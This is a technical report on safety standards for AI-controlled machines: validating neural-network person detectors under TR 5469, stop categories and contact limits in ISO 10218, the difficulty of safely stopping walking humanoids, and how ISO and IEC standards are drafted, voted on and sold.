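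TR 5469 contrasts validating a stopping function with verifying that a system detects people. Engineers can validate the stopping function on site by repeating the stop several times and checking that the measured values stay within limits. Verifying detection requires a large test database, whose size depends on the target failure rate. If someone steps into a machine's path once an hour, a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows one miss in ten million encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30 million independent encounters without a miss, and a thousand frames of the same person crossing the same aisle do not count as a thousand independent encounters.

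According to TR 5469, developers should also check whether the test set covers every identified hazard and all reasonable variations of it, whether it is large and diverse enough, and whether the results are stable under small changes to the input. They can include more of the rare but severe cases than occur in practice, but the resulting confidence interval still holds only if the test data are similar enough to what the machine meets in use. The specification may also have gaps. For example, "detect all pedestrians" doesn't specify whether a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian.

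### Four ways around the limit

Since testing alone cannot support a high grade, developers try to reduce how much depends on a single model.

A machine can use several models or sensors, any of which can stop it. Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person only once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as dim light, both miss about one person in 10,000. The second detector then reduces misses tenfold instead of a thousandfold, just as common-cause failures limit the benefit of a second contactor. Egawa and Mariani list ways to make channels more diverse, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data and types of sensor. Using different types of sensor seems the most promising, because a laser scanner doesn't need good lighting. But no sensor on the truck can detect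 a person hidden behind a rack, and each extra channel adds false stops.

Restricting the operating conditions makes it much easier to run representative tests, although the number of test hours stays the same. A warehouse, for example, can have constant lighting, marked aisles and a rule that everyone wears a reflective vest. This helps only while the conditions hold. A visitor may come in without a vest, and TR 5469 warns that the inputs can drift away from the training data even after a thorough analysis. Physical measures such as gates and speed limiters can enforce some of the conditions, but they cannot ensure that lenses are clean or that people wear vests.

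A runtime monitor checks the AI while it works and switches to a safe action when it detects a problem. This is effective when the AI controls movement, because a conventional device can compare the commanded speed with a limit and reduce it if necessary. Engineers call this arrangement a safety cage. If the limits are too simple, however, the limiter ends up determining how the machine behaves, and the AI brings no benefit. Monitoring perception is much harder, because the dangerous output of a person detector, "nobody there", is also its normal output. A monitor can look for unusual inputs or low confidence, but TR 5469 notes that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong outputs with high confidence. A conventional monitor that could reliably detect people would make the AI unnecessary for safety, and a learned monitor would need its own safety evidence.

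Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of samples. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change to an image within a stated bound will alter its classification. TR 5469 considers formal proof "hardly possible" for a whole AI application because of the size of its code. Better proof tools may remove that obstacle, but a more basic problem is that a proof needs an exact statement of what it must prove, and nobody has defined a person exactly in terms of pixels. A proof that small changes to an image do not alter its classification gives little assurance that the network will detect someone carrying a large box.

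### A forklift that brakes for people

A driverless forklift might use a camera and a neural network to detect people. When the network finds someone in the forklift's path, it signals a safety controller, which applies the brakes. The controller and brakes are conventional, and an engineer can calculate their PFHD and have them certified, but the decision to brake depends on what the network learned in training.

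Suppose the braking chain has a PFHD of 10⁻⁷ per hour, someone steps into the path once an hour, and the network misses one person in 10,000. The network would then fail to brake for someone 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or about once in 14 months of continuous operation. That is a thousand times the braking chain's failure rate and too high even for PL a, the lowest grade. Not every miss injures someone, since people can jump aside. But a certificate for the braking chain alone would cover only about 0.1% of the failures, and improving that chain would barely reduce the total.

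Under TR 5469 this network is at level A1, because it makes the decision on which safety depends. The same network on a truck with a driver might be at level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The level therefore depends on what the risk assessment relies on, which can change even if the product does not. If drivers come to trust the automatic braking and stop looking, or a manager removes a barrier because the trucks can now detect people, safety then depends on the network. AECL made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it removed interlocks and relied on software.

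Hardware can still guarantee that the truck brakes within a stated time once the signal arrives, and that the AI cannot then release the brakes. The safety controller can also require a fresh "path clear" signal several times a second and brake when that signal stops. This protects against a crashed program, a broken cable or a loss of power, but not against a network that keeps reporting a clear path while someone is standing in it.

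A speed limit that the AI cannot change does more, because it works whether or not the network detects the person. If the truck takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 3.75 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, but only 0.75 metres from 1 metre per second. If someone steps out two metres ahead, the truck cannot stop in time at the higher speed, even with a perfect detector. At the lower speed, it can stop in time if the detector works, and the impact is much weaker if it doesn't. The lower limit also slows the warehouse's work.

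The builder can also add a certified laser scanner that stops the truck for any object within a set distance. The network can then slow the truck earlier when it recognises a person farther away. If the network fails, the scanner still stops the truck for anything it can detect. TR 5469 describes this kind of redesign, which separates the hazard from the AI's influence and in effect moves the AI to level C.

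Such a truck also stops for pallets, plastic wrap and other trucks, so the customer will want the network to tell people from objects and cancel the unnecessary stops. As long as the network can only add stops, its mistakes cause delays, although sudden braking can also throw off a load. Once it can cancel the scanner's stops, it is back at level A1, and one wrong classification can send the truck into a person. A certificate for the scanner and brakes would therefore need to state whether the AI can override them.

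## Stopping a robot safely: contact limits, stop categories and walking machines

Robot standards specify when a robot must stop and how reliably, on the assumption that a stopped robot is safe. This is usually true of a forklift that has braked to a standstill or a robot arm that has lost power with its brakes on. The assumption fails for walking robots, because a humanoid that loses power falls over.

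### What ISO 10218 requires of an industrial robot

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that combine a robot with a gripper, workpieces and other machines. ISO published new editions of both in 2025. Both editions apply to industrial environments, which ISO (2025) describes as workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults.

The 2011 edition generally required PL d for all robot safety functions. The new Part 1 sets lower requirements for very weak robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a robot is in Class I if its arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm per second. Safety functions on Class I robots need only PL b or SIL 1. All other robots are in Class II, and their safety functions need PL d or SIL 2.

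Part 2 lists safety functions and gives each a default level, which a designer may depart from after a more thorough risk assessment. Experts disagree about whether this list is normative, meaning binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. Hartmann and colleagues say it is, while IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* (2026), written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, calls it informative. A law that relied on these levels would have to settle whether they are binding.

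ISO 10218 distinguishes three kinds of stop. An emergency stop halts all hazardous functions when someone presses the red button. A protective stop halts the robot when a device such as a light curtain detects a person. A normal stop is used at times such as the end of a shift and must not make the robot drop its load. According to IBF Solutions, the normal stop is also meant to keep workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

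The default for the emergency stop is PL c, one level below the PL d of the protective stop, because designers treat the emergency stop as a backup. It works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so they rely mainly on the protective stop.

Part 1 also covers limits on where the robot can move. These limits can be mechanical, electro-mechanical or software-based, and some can change while the robot works. A robot can therefore meet ISO 10218 with limits that exist only in a safety controller's software. The new edition makes it harder for an AI to change such limits unnoticed. It requires checksums that reveal altered safety settings, and its Part 2 requires protection against unauthorised changes.

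Cybersecurity requirements are new in both parts. Manufacturers and integrators must assess the threats, and if an attack could create a safety risk, the manufacturer must add measures such as user authentication and encrypted communication. A builder who lets a general-purpose model control the robot should include the model in this assessment, because a model with permission to rewrite the safety settings could make the robot unsafe without an attack.

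### How hard a robot may touch someone

Some robots work without a fence. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as a person approaches. Hand-guided control lets a person lead the arm. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people, but only gently.

The contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, most of which is now in Part 2. It gives maximum forces and pressures for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds. It has separate limits for transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, and quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps it, for example against a table. Integrators must now measure the forces and pressures and assess contact with the head and face separately.

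Both force and pressure need limits because the same force can be harmless or cause a deep cut, depending on the area of contact. A robot pressing with 50 newtons through a pad of 10 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 0.05 newtons per square millimetre. If it presses with the same force through a blade whose edge touches one square millimetre of skin, the pressure is a thousand times higher. Rounded edges and soft surfaces can therefore improve safety as much as a weaker motor.

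For this reason the 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, can be collaborative. This is sensible for a factory, where an integrator can measure the contact forces once and then leave the cell unchanged. It suits a robot run by a general-purpose model much less well, because the robot may pick up a tool that nobody tested. If it picked up a knife, as in Grover's experiment, the force limit would still hold, but the pressure measurements would no longer apply.

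### Robots that ISO 10218 leaves out

The scope published by ISO (2025) excludes medical and healthcare robots, prosthetics, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. It also excludes underwater, police, military, airborne and space robots. ANSI, the US standards organisation, lists further exclusions for Part 2, including multi-purpose lifting machines, such as cranes and forklifts, and equipment for lifting people.

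ISO 10218 only partly covers mobile robots. Its definition of an industrial robot now mentions mobile platforms, but Part 2 excludes integrating robots into driverless trucks or mobile platforms. The standard can thus apply to an arm mounted on a moving base, but not to the risks of the base driving around.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13482 covers robots outside industry, including mobile robots in homes. ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots. None of these covers a robot that has to balance while it works in a factory. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice of a proposed new standard, cites this gap as the reason for the proposal and says such robots are already in use.

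### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping. They differ in whether and when the machine loses power, according to *Stop Categories*, a page in Universal Robots' manual.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or its brakes engage | Off |
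| 1 | The controls bring the machine to a standstill, then power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to a standstill | On |

A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the machine's controls, so it works even if they have crashed. But it can be rough, and a fast arm may keep swinging for some distance or drop its load. A category 1 stop is smoother because the motors do the braking. If the controls fail to brake, a timer can still cut the power.

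Category 2 has no such fallback, so the machine stands still only as long as its controls keep it there. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, builders may not use category 2 to shut down a machine in a dangerous situation. ISO 10218-1 includes a safety function that monitors a powered robot at standstill, but for an ordinary arm, that function can cut the power if the robot moves.

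### When cutting the power is the hazard

An ordinary machine has a passive safe state, meaning that once the power is off, it stays safe without any energy or computation. A walking robot's safe state is active, because the robot stays upright only while a program keeps adjusting its joints. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call the resulting difficulty the fail-passive gap. An emergency stop is supposed to work when the control software fails, but a humanoid needs that software to stop without falling.

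The fall itself can injure people. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written by members of an IEEE study group, reports that current humanoids average 66 kg and 163 cm in height. Most have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. A robot like this can fall on a child or an elderly person and trap them, even if it never touched anyone while walking.

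A humanoid robot can tip over if it halts too abruptly, so stopping harder does not always help. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the command arrives, and a safety calculation has to use the longest possible time.

### The experiment on a Unitree G1

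Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, to find where the existing methods stop working. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

The light curtain and an emergency stop button were connected to a certified safety controller, which sent stop commands to the robot by radio using PROFIsafe. This protocol treats the radio link as unreliable, so it numbers the messages, checks them for corruption and runs a watchdog timer that triggers a stop if valid messages cease. After any stop, someone had to reset the system by hand before the robot could move again.

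On a normal machine, contactors at the end of this chain would cut the power. On the G1, a software controller on the ordinary onboard computer received the stop command and sent the walking program a command to stand still. Neither that computer nor the walking program has a safety rating. Established methods exist for rating the sensors and the safety controller, but nobody has a PFHD for the steps after the stop command reaches the robot. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the whole system. They also left the robot's own laser-based obstacle stop out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

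They then worked out how long a stop takes, using data sheets, configured settings and their own measurements.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Setting |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the watchdog acts | Measured, setting |
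| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a standing halt | 300–1,000 ms | Measured |

Ding and colleagues give the worst case as about 1.1 seconds. The robot accounts for about 91% of this, so a faster light curtain or safety controller would make little difference. But the total is 1.1 seconds only if the radio message takes its normal 39 ms. If it takes the full 192 ms that the watchdog allows, the total is about 1.27 seconds, which is a better worst-case figure.

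### How far away the light curtain must be

ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard:

S = K × T + C.

K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm per second for walking. T is the total time to stop. C allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it detects them. C equals 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

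With T = 1.1 seconds, K × T is 1.76 metres, and the curtain must be that distance plus C from the robot. If the curtain detects objects of 30 mm, C is 128 mm and the total distance is 1.89 metres. With the slower radio message, K × T alone is about 2.04 metres.

If the cell's open side is one of the long ones, the cell is only 1.5 metres deep, and even a robot at the back would be too close to a curtain mounted at the opening. The curtain would have to stand well in front of the cell, taking up floor space that a small cell was meant to save. By comparison, an arm with a total stopping time of 0.3 seconds would need a separation of only 0.48 metres plus C.

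The formula also assumes a stationary hazard, but a humanoid can walk towards the person. At half a metre per second, it would cover another 0.55 metres in 1.1 seconds, plus the distance it needs to slow down. Ding and colleagues therefore restrict the robot's speed and the points it may walk to. Those restrictions become part of the safety argument, so something other than the walking program should enforce them.

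### Twelve successful stops

Ding and colleagues report results only for stops after a loss of communication. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the wired connection and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

This is good evidence that the watchdog works and that losing the radio link does not normally topple the robot. However, the slowest stop took longer than the 1.1 seconds used in the distance calculation, and slightly longer than the 1.19-second total of the watchdog limit and the slowest measured halt. Using 1.3 seconds would raise K × T to 2.08 metres.

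Twelve trials are also far too few to show that falls are rare. A robot that falls in 22% of such stops would still have a 5% chance of getting through twelve independent trials without falling, so the test cannot rule out a fall rate of one in five.

More trials of the same kind would not close the fail-passive gap, because in all twelve the fault was outside the robot and the walking program was working normally. The trials did not include a crash of that program, a disabled balance sensor, an overloaded motor or a push while the robot was stopping. An ordinary machine has contactors for those failures. Ding and colleagues also planned tests in which someone crosses the light curtain or presses the emergency stop while the robot walks or handles the cube, but they left the reliability and stopping-distance results to a later study.

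Under IEC 60204-1, the robot's standing halt looks more like a category 2 stop than a category 1 stop, to which it has been tentatively compared, because the power stays on after the robot has stopped. A category 1 stop would require the robot to switch off its motors at the end, and it would then fall.

### Ways to close the gap

One proposal, which Ding and colleagues plan to work on, is to put a safety-rated computer on the robot. It could receive the stop command and run the watchdog with a known failure rate, so the certified part of the chain would extend to the robot. The computer would not be enough on its own, because the walking program would still have to keep the robot upright.

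Another proposal is to make the robot safe without power before switching it off. Researchers have long studied how humanoids can fall with less damage, and a controlled descent would go further by having the robot kneel or sit down first. A hardware timer could then cut the power after a few seconds, whatever the software was doing, which would make this a real category 1 stop. If the software failed halfway, the robot would still fall, though perhaps from a lower height. The descent also takes time and needs clear floor, and it may be the wrong response when someone is lying at the robot's feet. Still, this is the most promising of the proposals for robots that work near people, because the robot would depend on its balance software for a few seconds instead of for as long as it remained stopped.

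Software can also predict whether a stop would succeed. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this for a G1 carrying objects. They recorded the robot's posture and movement at many moments during the task, recreated each moment in a simulator and triggered a stop. A moment counted as safe if the simulated robot reached a stable standing posture without falling or hitting anything. The network learned to tell safe moments from unsafe ones, so that it could stop the robot while a stop would still succeed.

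The training data are a reason to be cautious about the twelve successful trials. When Sun and colleagues sampled moments evenly from simulated runs, stopping was unsafe in about 28% of them. Usually the robot stayed upright with its legs still, but its arms hit something on the way to the resting posture because the stopping program had no information about the surroundings. Ding and colleagues checked whether their robot stayed upright, which would not reveal such collisions unless they also looked for them.

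On recordings from five new runs of a real G1, the monitor correctly classified 94% of the unsafe moments and 70% of the safe ones. In simulation, its accuracy on unsafe moments dropped from 89% to 75% when the floor had more grip than usual, because the robot tripped in ways that were not in the network's training data. In another simulated test, Sun and colleagues could raise accuracy on unsafe moments above 99% by making the monitor more cautious, but it would then have stopped the robot in 38% of safe moments.

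Accuracy above 99% does not satisfy SIL 2, although they argue that it does. SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands only for functions that rarely have to act. A monitor that judges the robot continuously must instead meet a limit on failures per hour. Converting the percentage of correctly classified moments into an hourly failure rate requires knowing how often unsafe moments occur.

Like the forklift's neural network, the monitor could still reduce accidents if it is only allowed to add stops. Sun and colleagues also suggest using it to discourage stops that come too early, but then a wrong prediction could delay or prevent an emergency stop.

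The remaining option is to keep people away from the robot. Inside a locked fence, a humanoid can fall without hurting anyone, and existing interlocks can ensure that it is sitting down or hanging from a support, with its power off, before the gate opens. The fence must be far enough away that the robot cannot fall onto or through it. Fencing is the only one of these solutions that builders can justify today with ordinary methods, but it gives up much of the reason for buying a humanoid, which is that it can work alongside people in spaces built for them.

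### What the draft ISO 25785-1 would cover

ISO is writing a standard specifically for these machines, ISO 25785-1, which was at the committee-draft stage in early December 2026. It would cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The robots can have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, with any number of arms. A planned second part would cover their integration into workplaces, much as Part 2 of ISO 10218 does for robot arms.

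The draft excludes robots in non-industrial environments, so it would not apply to a humanoid that does housework. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a factory humanoid that a person steers remotely, even though that robot would topple as easily as an autonomous one if it lost power.

*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, explains that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. This avoids fixing today's designs in a standard while the technology is changing quickly. But balance software alone could meet a requirement that the robot reach a stable state after a stop command, if the manufacturer can justify the software's reliability. To require hardware-level enforcement, the standard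 would also have to specify what must happen when that software fails.

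## Who writes the standards, and how

No single committee could write the whole requirement for a hardware limit on a walking robot. For example, a government might want every factory humanoid to have a circuit, separate from the walking software, that cuts power to the motors if the robot has not sat down within five seconds of a stop command. Five international committees are each already responsible for part of that requirement.

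| Question | Committee | Its documents |
|---|---|---|
| How reliable must the circuit be? | IEC SC 65A | IEC 61508 |
| How does a machine's electrical system stop it? | IEC TC 44 | IEC 62061, IEC 60204-1 |
| What must any machine's protective controls do? | ISO/TC 199 | ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1, ISO 13855 |
| When must a robot stop, and in what posture? | ISO/TC 299 | ISO 10218, ISO 13482, ISO 25785-1 |
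| What if a learned model can trigger or delay the stop? | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | TR 5469, TS 22440 |

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations whose members represent countries. IEC covers electrical technology and ISO covers most other fields. JTC 1 is their joint committee for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. SC 65A writes the basic functional-safety rules that other committees adapt, a role the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* calls a "safety pilot function". SC 42 and SC 65A share a working group for TS 22440. The second part of TS 22440 will contain guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

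In Europe, CEN and CENELEC adopt many ISO and IEC standards as European standards. CEN/TC 310 handles robot standards and, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, began a European version of the walking-robot standard on 9 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act.

The United States relies mostly on private bodies to write standards. A3, the robot industry's trade association, publishes R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, and R15.08 for industrial mobile robots. UL Standards & Engagement writes product safety standards, including one for consumer and service robots. ASTM is strongest in test methods, and IEEE, the engineers' association, is strongest in metrics and in the ethics of autonomous systems. NIST, a federal agency, contributes measurements and voluntary frameworks but does not regulate robots.

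### Overlaps and gaps

R15.08-1, a published American standard, is the only safety standard that does not exclude legged robots, according to Prather and Keller. It considers only one cause of tipping over, a payload that is too heavy or too far from the base. A walking robot can therefore be covered by the standard even though it requires no test of the robot's balance.

Several standards bodies could take responsibility for humanoid robots in the home. The draft of ISO 25785-1 excludes these robots and refers readers to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. ISO 13482 calls for makers to minimise mechanical instability and, as Prather and Keller point out, relies on two stability standards written for wheelchairs. IEC has a committee for household appliances, and UL has a robot standard. None of these gives makers a test for whether a two-legged machine can stop without falling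 on someone.

Committees exchange documents through formal liaisons. ISO lists 23 committees that can see the documents of TC 299, which is deciding how a humanoid should stop. The list includes SC 42 and TC 199, but not TC 44, which defines stop categories, or SC 65A, which defines SILs. TC 299 therefore has no formal link to either, although many experts sit on several committees and share knowledge between them.

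Responsibility for deliberate attack also passes from one committee to another. The new edition of IEC 61508 sets requirements on "malevolent action" only in the hazard and risk analysis, according to IEC (2026), and refers readers to the security standard IEC 62443. This split works for a light curtain, but it leaves out the main threat to a limit on an AI chip, which is an owner who wants to defeat it. The new edition moves its semiconductor material into a separate document, IEC 61508-2-1, which covers chips that carry out safety functions, not limits on what a chip may compute. TC 299's remit also excludes military robots, so it does not cover the hardware limits of an armed one.

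A general rule may fit best in ISO 25874, which would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. ISO dates the latest step in its working draft to 4 January 2026. If the standard required that no AI may change a robot's safety limits, that rule would apply to robots in both factories and homes. A standard for a specific type of robot could still set a different rule, because in machinery safety the more specific standard takes precedence.

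### From proposal to publication

A new standard starts as a proposal to a committee. Under the rules that ISO and IEC share, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it, and a minimum number must agree to provide experts. The minimum is five for a committee as large as TC 299, which has 33 participating members.

A working group then writes the text. For humanoids, this is Working Group 12 of TC 299. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* reports 40 to 50 experts at a meeting in Barcelona. According to Novanta, meetings typically last several days, and smaller groups draft text between meetings. ISO does not pay the experts. Their employers cover their time and travel, and in some countries the national body also charges a fee.

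When the group has a text, the committee circulates it as a committee draft, and countries send comments. The next version, called a draft international standard at ISO and a committee draft for vote at IEC, goes to all national members for about 12 weeks. According to ISO (2026), at least 75% of the members casting a vote must approve it, so if 40 countries vote, 11 can block it. A final draft then goes to a confirmation vote, which lasts six weeks at IEC. If the draft passes, ISO or IEC publishes it as a standard.

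Technical specifications such as TS 22440 need a two-thirds majority in the committee and skip the two wider votes. This saves time, but fewer countries have agreed to the text.

Because countries rather than companies vote, much of the argument takes place in national committees. For example, the BSI committee GEL/65/1 sets the British position on IEC 61508, and the 61508 Association, an industry group, can nominate members to it. Anyone who wants a new requirement should raise it there early, because a working group can add a clause in an afternoon, whereas a major addition after the enquiry vote may force the committee to vote again.

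### Where the drafts stand

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-1* (2025), a 12-week vote on Part 1 of the third edition opened on 14 February 2025. IEC registered the final text of Part 2 on 29 May 2026 and Part 3 on 1 June. Final voting on Parts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026.

One catalogue listed 7 September 2026 as the forecast publication date for Part 1, which proved too early. The 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027. Its forecast deserves some caution, because the association's page also dates the enquiry draft to early 2026, a year later than the catalogues do. The latest amendment to IEC 62061 was in its final vote until 16 January 2026, according to IEC (2025), and was published nine weeks later, on 20 March. The same interval would put publication of IEC 61508 in mid-January 2027 if the vote succeeded,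 consistent with the association's forecast. But that amendment was only four pages long, so a revision in several parts could well take longer.

ISO 25785-1 is moving faster. ISO listed it as a working draft in June 2025, and Novanta describes a three-year plan starting that July, which points to publication around July 2028. The committee draft was registered in May 2026 and was still at that stage in early December, with the enquiry vote, any final vote and publication to come. A government that wants hardware to cut the robot's power regardless of what the balance software does can still ask for that in this draft. It would have to wait for an amendment or a fourth edition to add this to IEC 61508.

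TS 22440 began as a single document, but on 6 May 2024 ISO and IEC ended that project and registered three parts in its place. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains the worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 and TS 22440 is not yet out, the basic standard will refer developers of AI safety functions to unpublished requirements.

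### The IEEE study group's plan

In September 2025 an IEEE study group published its findings on what humanoid standards lack. More than 60 people contributed, according to Oitzman (2025) in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*. The group had no mandate to write a standard. Prather, Keller and others edited its report, which was organized around three themes and meant to show standards bodies where to start.

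The first theme is classification. The group declined to define "humanoid", because any definition would be too narrow or would cover almost everything. It suggested sorting all robots by what they can do. One example scale runs from 0 for a robot fixed to the floor, through 1 for a mobile robot that remains stable when switched off and 2 for one that balances only under active control, to 4 for one that climbs and grasps handrails. The step from 1 to 2 matters most for hardware enforcement, because a contactor can stop a robot at level 0 or 1 without toppling it. A humanoid torso on a broad wheeled base could therefore use an ordinary emergency stop.

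The group considers stability the most urgent theme. Standards use the word inconsistently, to mean either that a control system settles or that a robot does not fall over. There were no published test methods for humanoids. The group also doubts that failures per hour is the right measure, because a robot can fall with every component working, and whether it falls depends on what it was doing and where. It recommends the approach of the car industry's ISO 21448, which covers such cases.

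The third theme is how people react to humanoids. For example, a red stop button on the robot's chest is always close by, but someone has to walk up to a machine that may be falling to press it, so the group suggests considering new kinds of remote stop. The group also reviewed nine uses. It found warehouse work mostly manageable with existing standards and some extra guidance, while outdoor delivery combines unstable ground, weather, unpredictable people and the risk of cyberattack.

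In a push test, for example, the proposed division of labour would have IEEE define a measure of how close a robot is to falling, ASTM specify how hard and how often to push it, and ISO and IEC set the result it must achieve. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* adds NIST to the bodies responsible for measurement and ANSI to those that set safety requirements. A joint working group of ISO, IEEE and ASTM would coordinate the work, starting with stability.

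This order is sensible in principle, since a pass mark means little without an agreed test, but the work has not followed it. ISO had a committee draft of its safety standard within a year, while the tests that should inform it were still under development. ISO is also writing its own performance test for legged service robots, ISO 18646-5, which overlaps with ASTM's proposed role. ASTM is not in liaison with TC 299, although IEEE is.

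The joint working group would not include IEC, whose committees are responsible for the standards on SILs and on cutting a machine's power. For hardware enforcement, this is a more serious omission. The plan could produce an excellent test of how well balance software recovers from a push, but leave nobody responsible for standards on the device that acts when the software crashes.

### Are standards too slow?

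If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears in early 2027, it will come almost 17 years after the second. Over that period, neural networks went from a research topic to controlling robots. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier wrote in October 2026 that humanoids would leave their fences within 18 months, or by April 2028, about three months before ISO 25785-1 is due. China's industry ministry, by contrast, has proposed writing at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

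Defenders reply that a basic standard ought to change rarely, because many others depend on it. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the core principles of functional safety have held since 2010. More specific standards change sooner. IEC 62061, for instance, had a new edition in 2021 and amendments in 2024 and 2026.

Shortening the votes would not speed up the process much. For IEC 61508-1, which had already taken years to draft, 91 weeks passed between the opening of the enquiry vote and the close of the final vote. The two votes took up about 18 of those weeks, and the rest went on resolving comments and preparing the text.

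For humanoids, a lack of evidence is at least as large an obstacle as procedure. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of them on physical safety and fewer on standardisation. Prather and Keller write that researchers have built many benchmarks for humanoids, including in a five-year European project, but that none had become part of a standard. A committee that rushed a standard in 2026 would have had to use experiments as small as Ding and colleagues' twelve stops to set limits on falling.

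The criticism is much stronger for AI in safety functions. SC 42 had described the problem well by January 2024, when it published TR 5469, yet the new IEC 61508 still leaves the technical answer to another document.

### Who sits on the committees

The companies that must follow a standard help to write it. Novanta, which supplies components to robot makers, says the benefits of taking part include shaping the text and getting early sight of "market expectations and regulatory direction". Of the four outside organisations that have liaison status with TC 299, two represent robotics and two represent engineers. None represents workers or consumers, the people a robot might injure.

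Industry participation is useful because manufacturers know how their contactors fail and how long their robots take to stop. A standard written without them might be impossible to meet. But manufacturers have conflicting interests. A robot maker may want to meet a requirement with software it already has, while a seller of safety controllers profits if the standard demands separate hardware. Industry influence can therefore work for or against a hardware requirement, and a requirement that suits one supplier's product deserves as much suspicion as a weak one.

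Other groups can take part through national committees, and the EU helps fund organisations that represent workers and consumers in European standardisation. But taking part does not guarantee influence. The published TR 5469, for example, kept the technology classes that Steimers and Bömer of the German accident insurers had criticised. The committee may have rejected their criticism on its merits, but outsiders have little chance of judging that because committee discussions are not public.

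### Paying to read the rules

Most of these texts are for sale. IEC (2026) charges 840 Swiss francs for IEC 62061 with its amendments, and IEC charges 2,088 francs, after a 15% discount, for the process industry's functional-safety series. TR 5469, which contains no requirements, costs €240.79. In Germany, DIN (2025) offered even the draft of IEC 61508-1 from €74.04, and the public comment period opened more than six months after the international enquiry vote had closed. These sums are small for a robot maker but add up for a start-up, trade union or researcher who needs a dozen standards that refer to one another.

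The standards bodies reply that sales pay for editing, meetings and upkeep. If the texts were free, the money would have to come from governments or participants, and higher fees for participants would make the committees more dependent on large companies. Some bodies partly address this. BSI, for example, lets registered users read many drafts online for free while comments are open.

The EU's Court of Justice has limited this model. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org in the US, which puts laws and standards online, and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions on 5 March 2024 in case C-588/21 P.

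A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the Court treated such standards as part of EU law. People must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of the companies whose products they use. The Court held that this was an overriding public interest, which under the EU's rules on access to documents outweighed the commercial interests.

The judgment gave people a right to request copies of harmonised standards from the Commission. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect these standards, and it did not order anyone to publish them free of charge. ISO and IEC later sued the Commission in the General Court over its decision to release standards based on their texts.

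In the United States, ASTM and two other standards bodies had sued the same non-profit. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that it was fair use to post standards incorporated into law without charging for them.

The European ruling helps only partly with hardware enforcement. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, as Gofore notes, so the ruling does not cover it. The ruling might one day cover the European version of ISO 25785-1, the humanoid standard. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, links that version to the EU's Machinery Regulation but does not yet mark it as harmonised. Even if it is harmonised, a union safety officer who obtained it from the Commission might find that it defines the reliability of the stop by reference to another standard, and have to buy that one.

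## How European law makes machine safety standards binding

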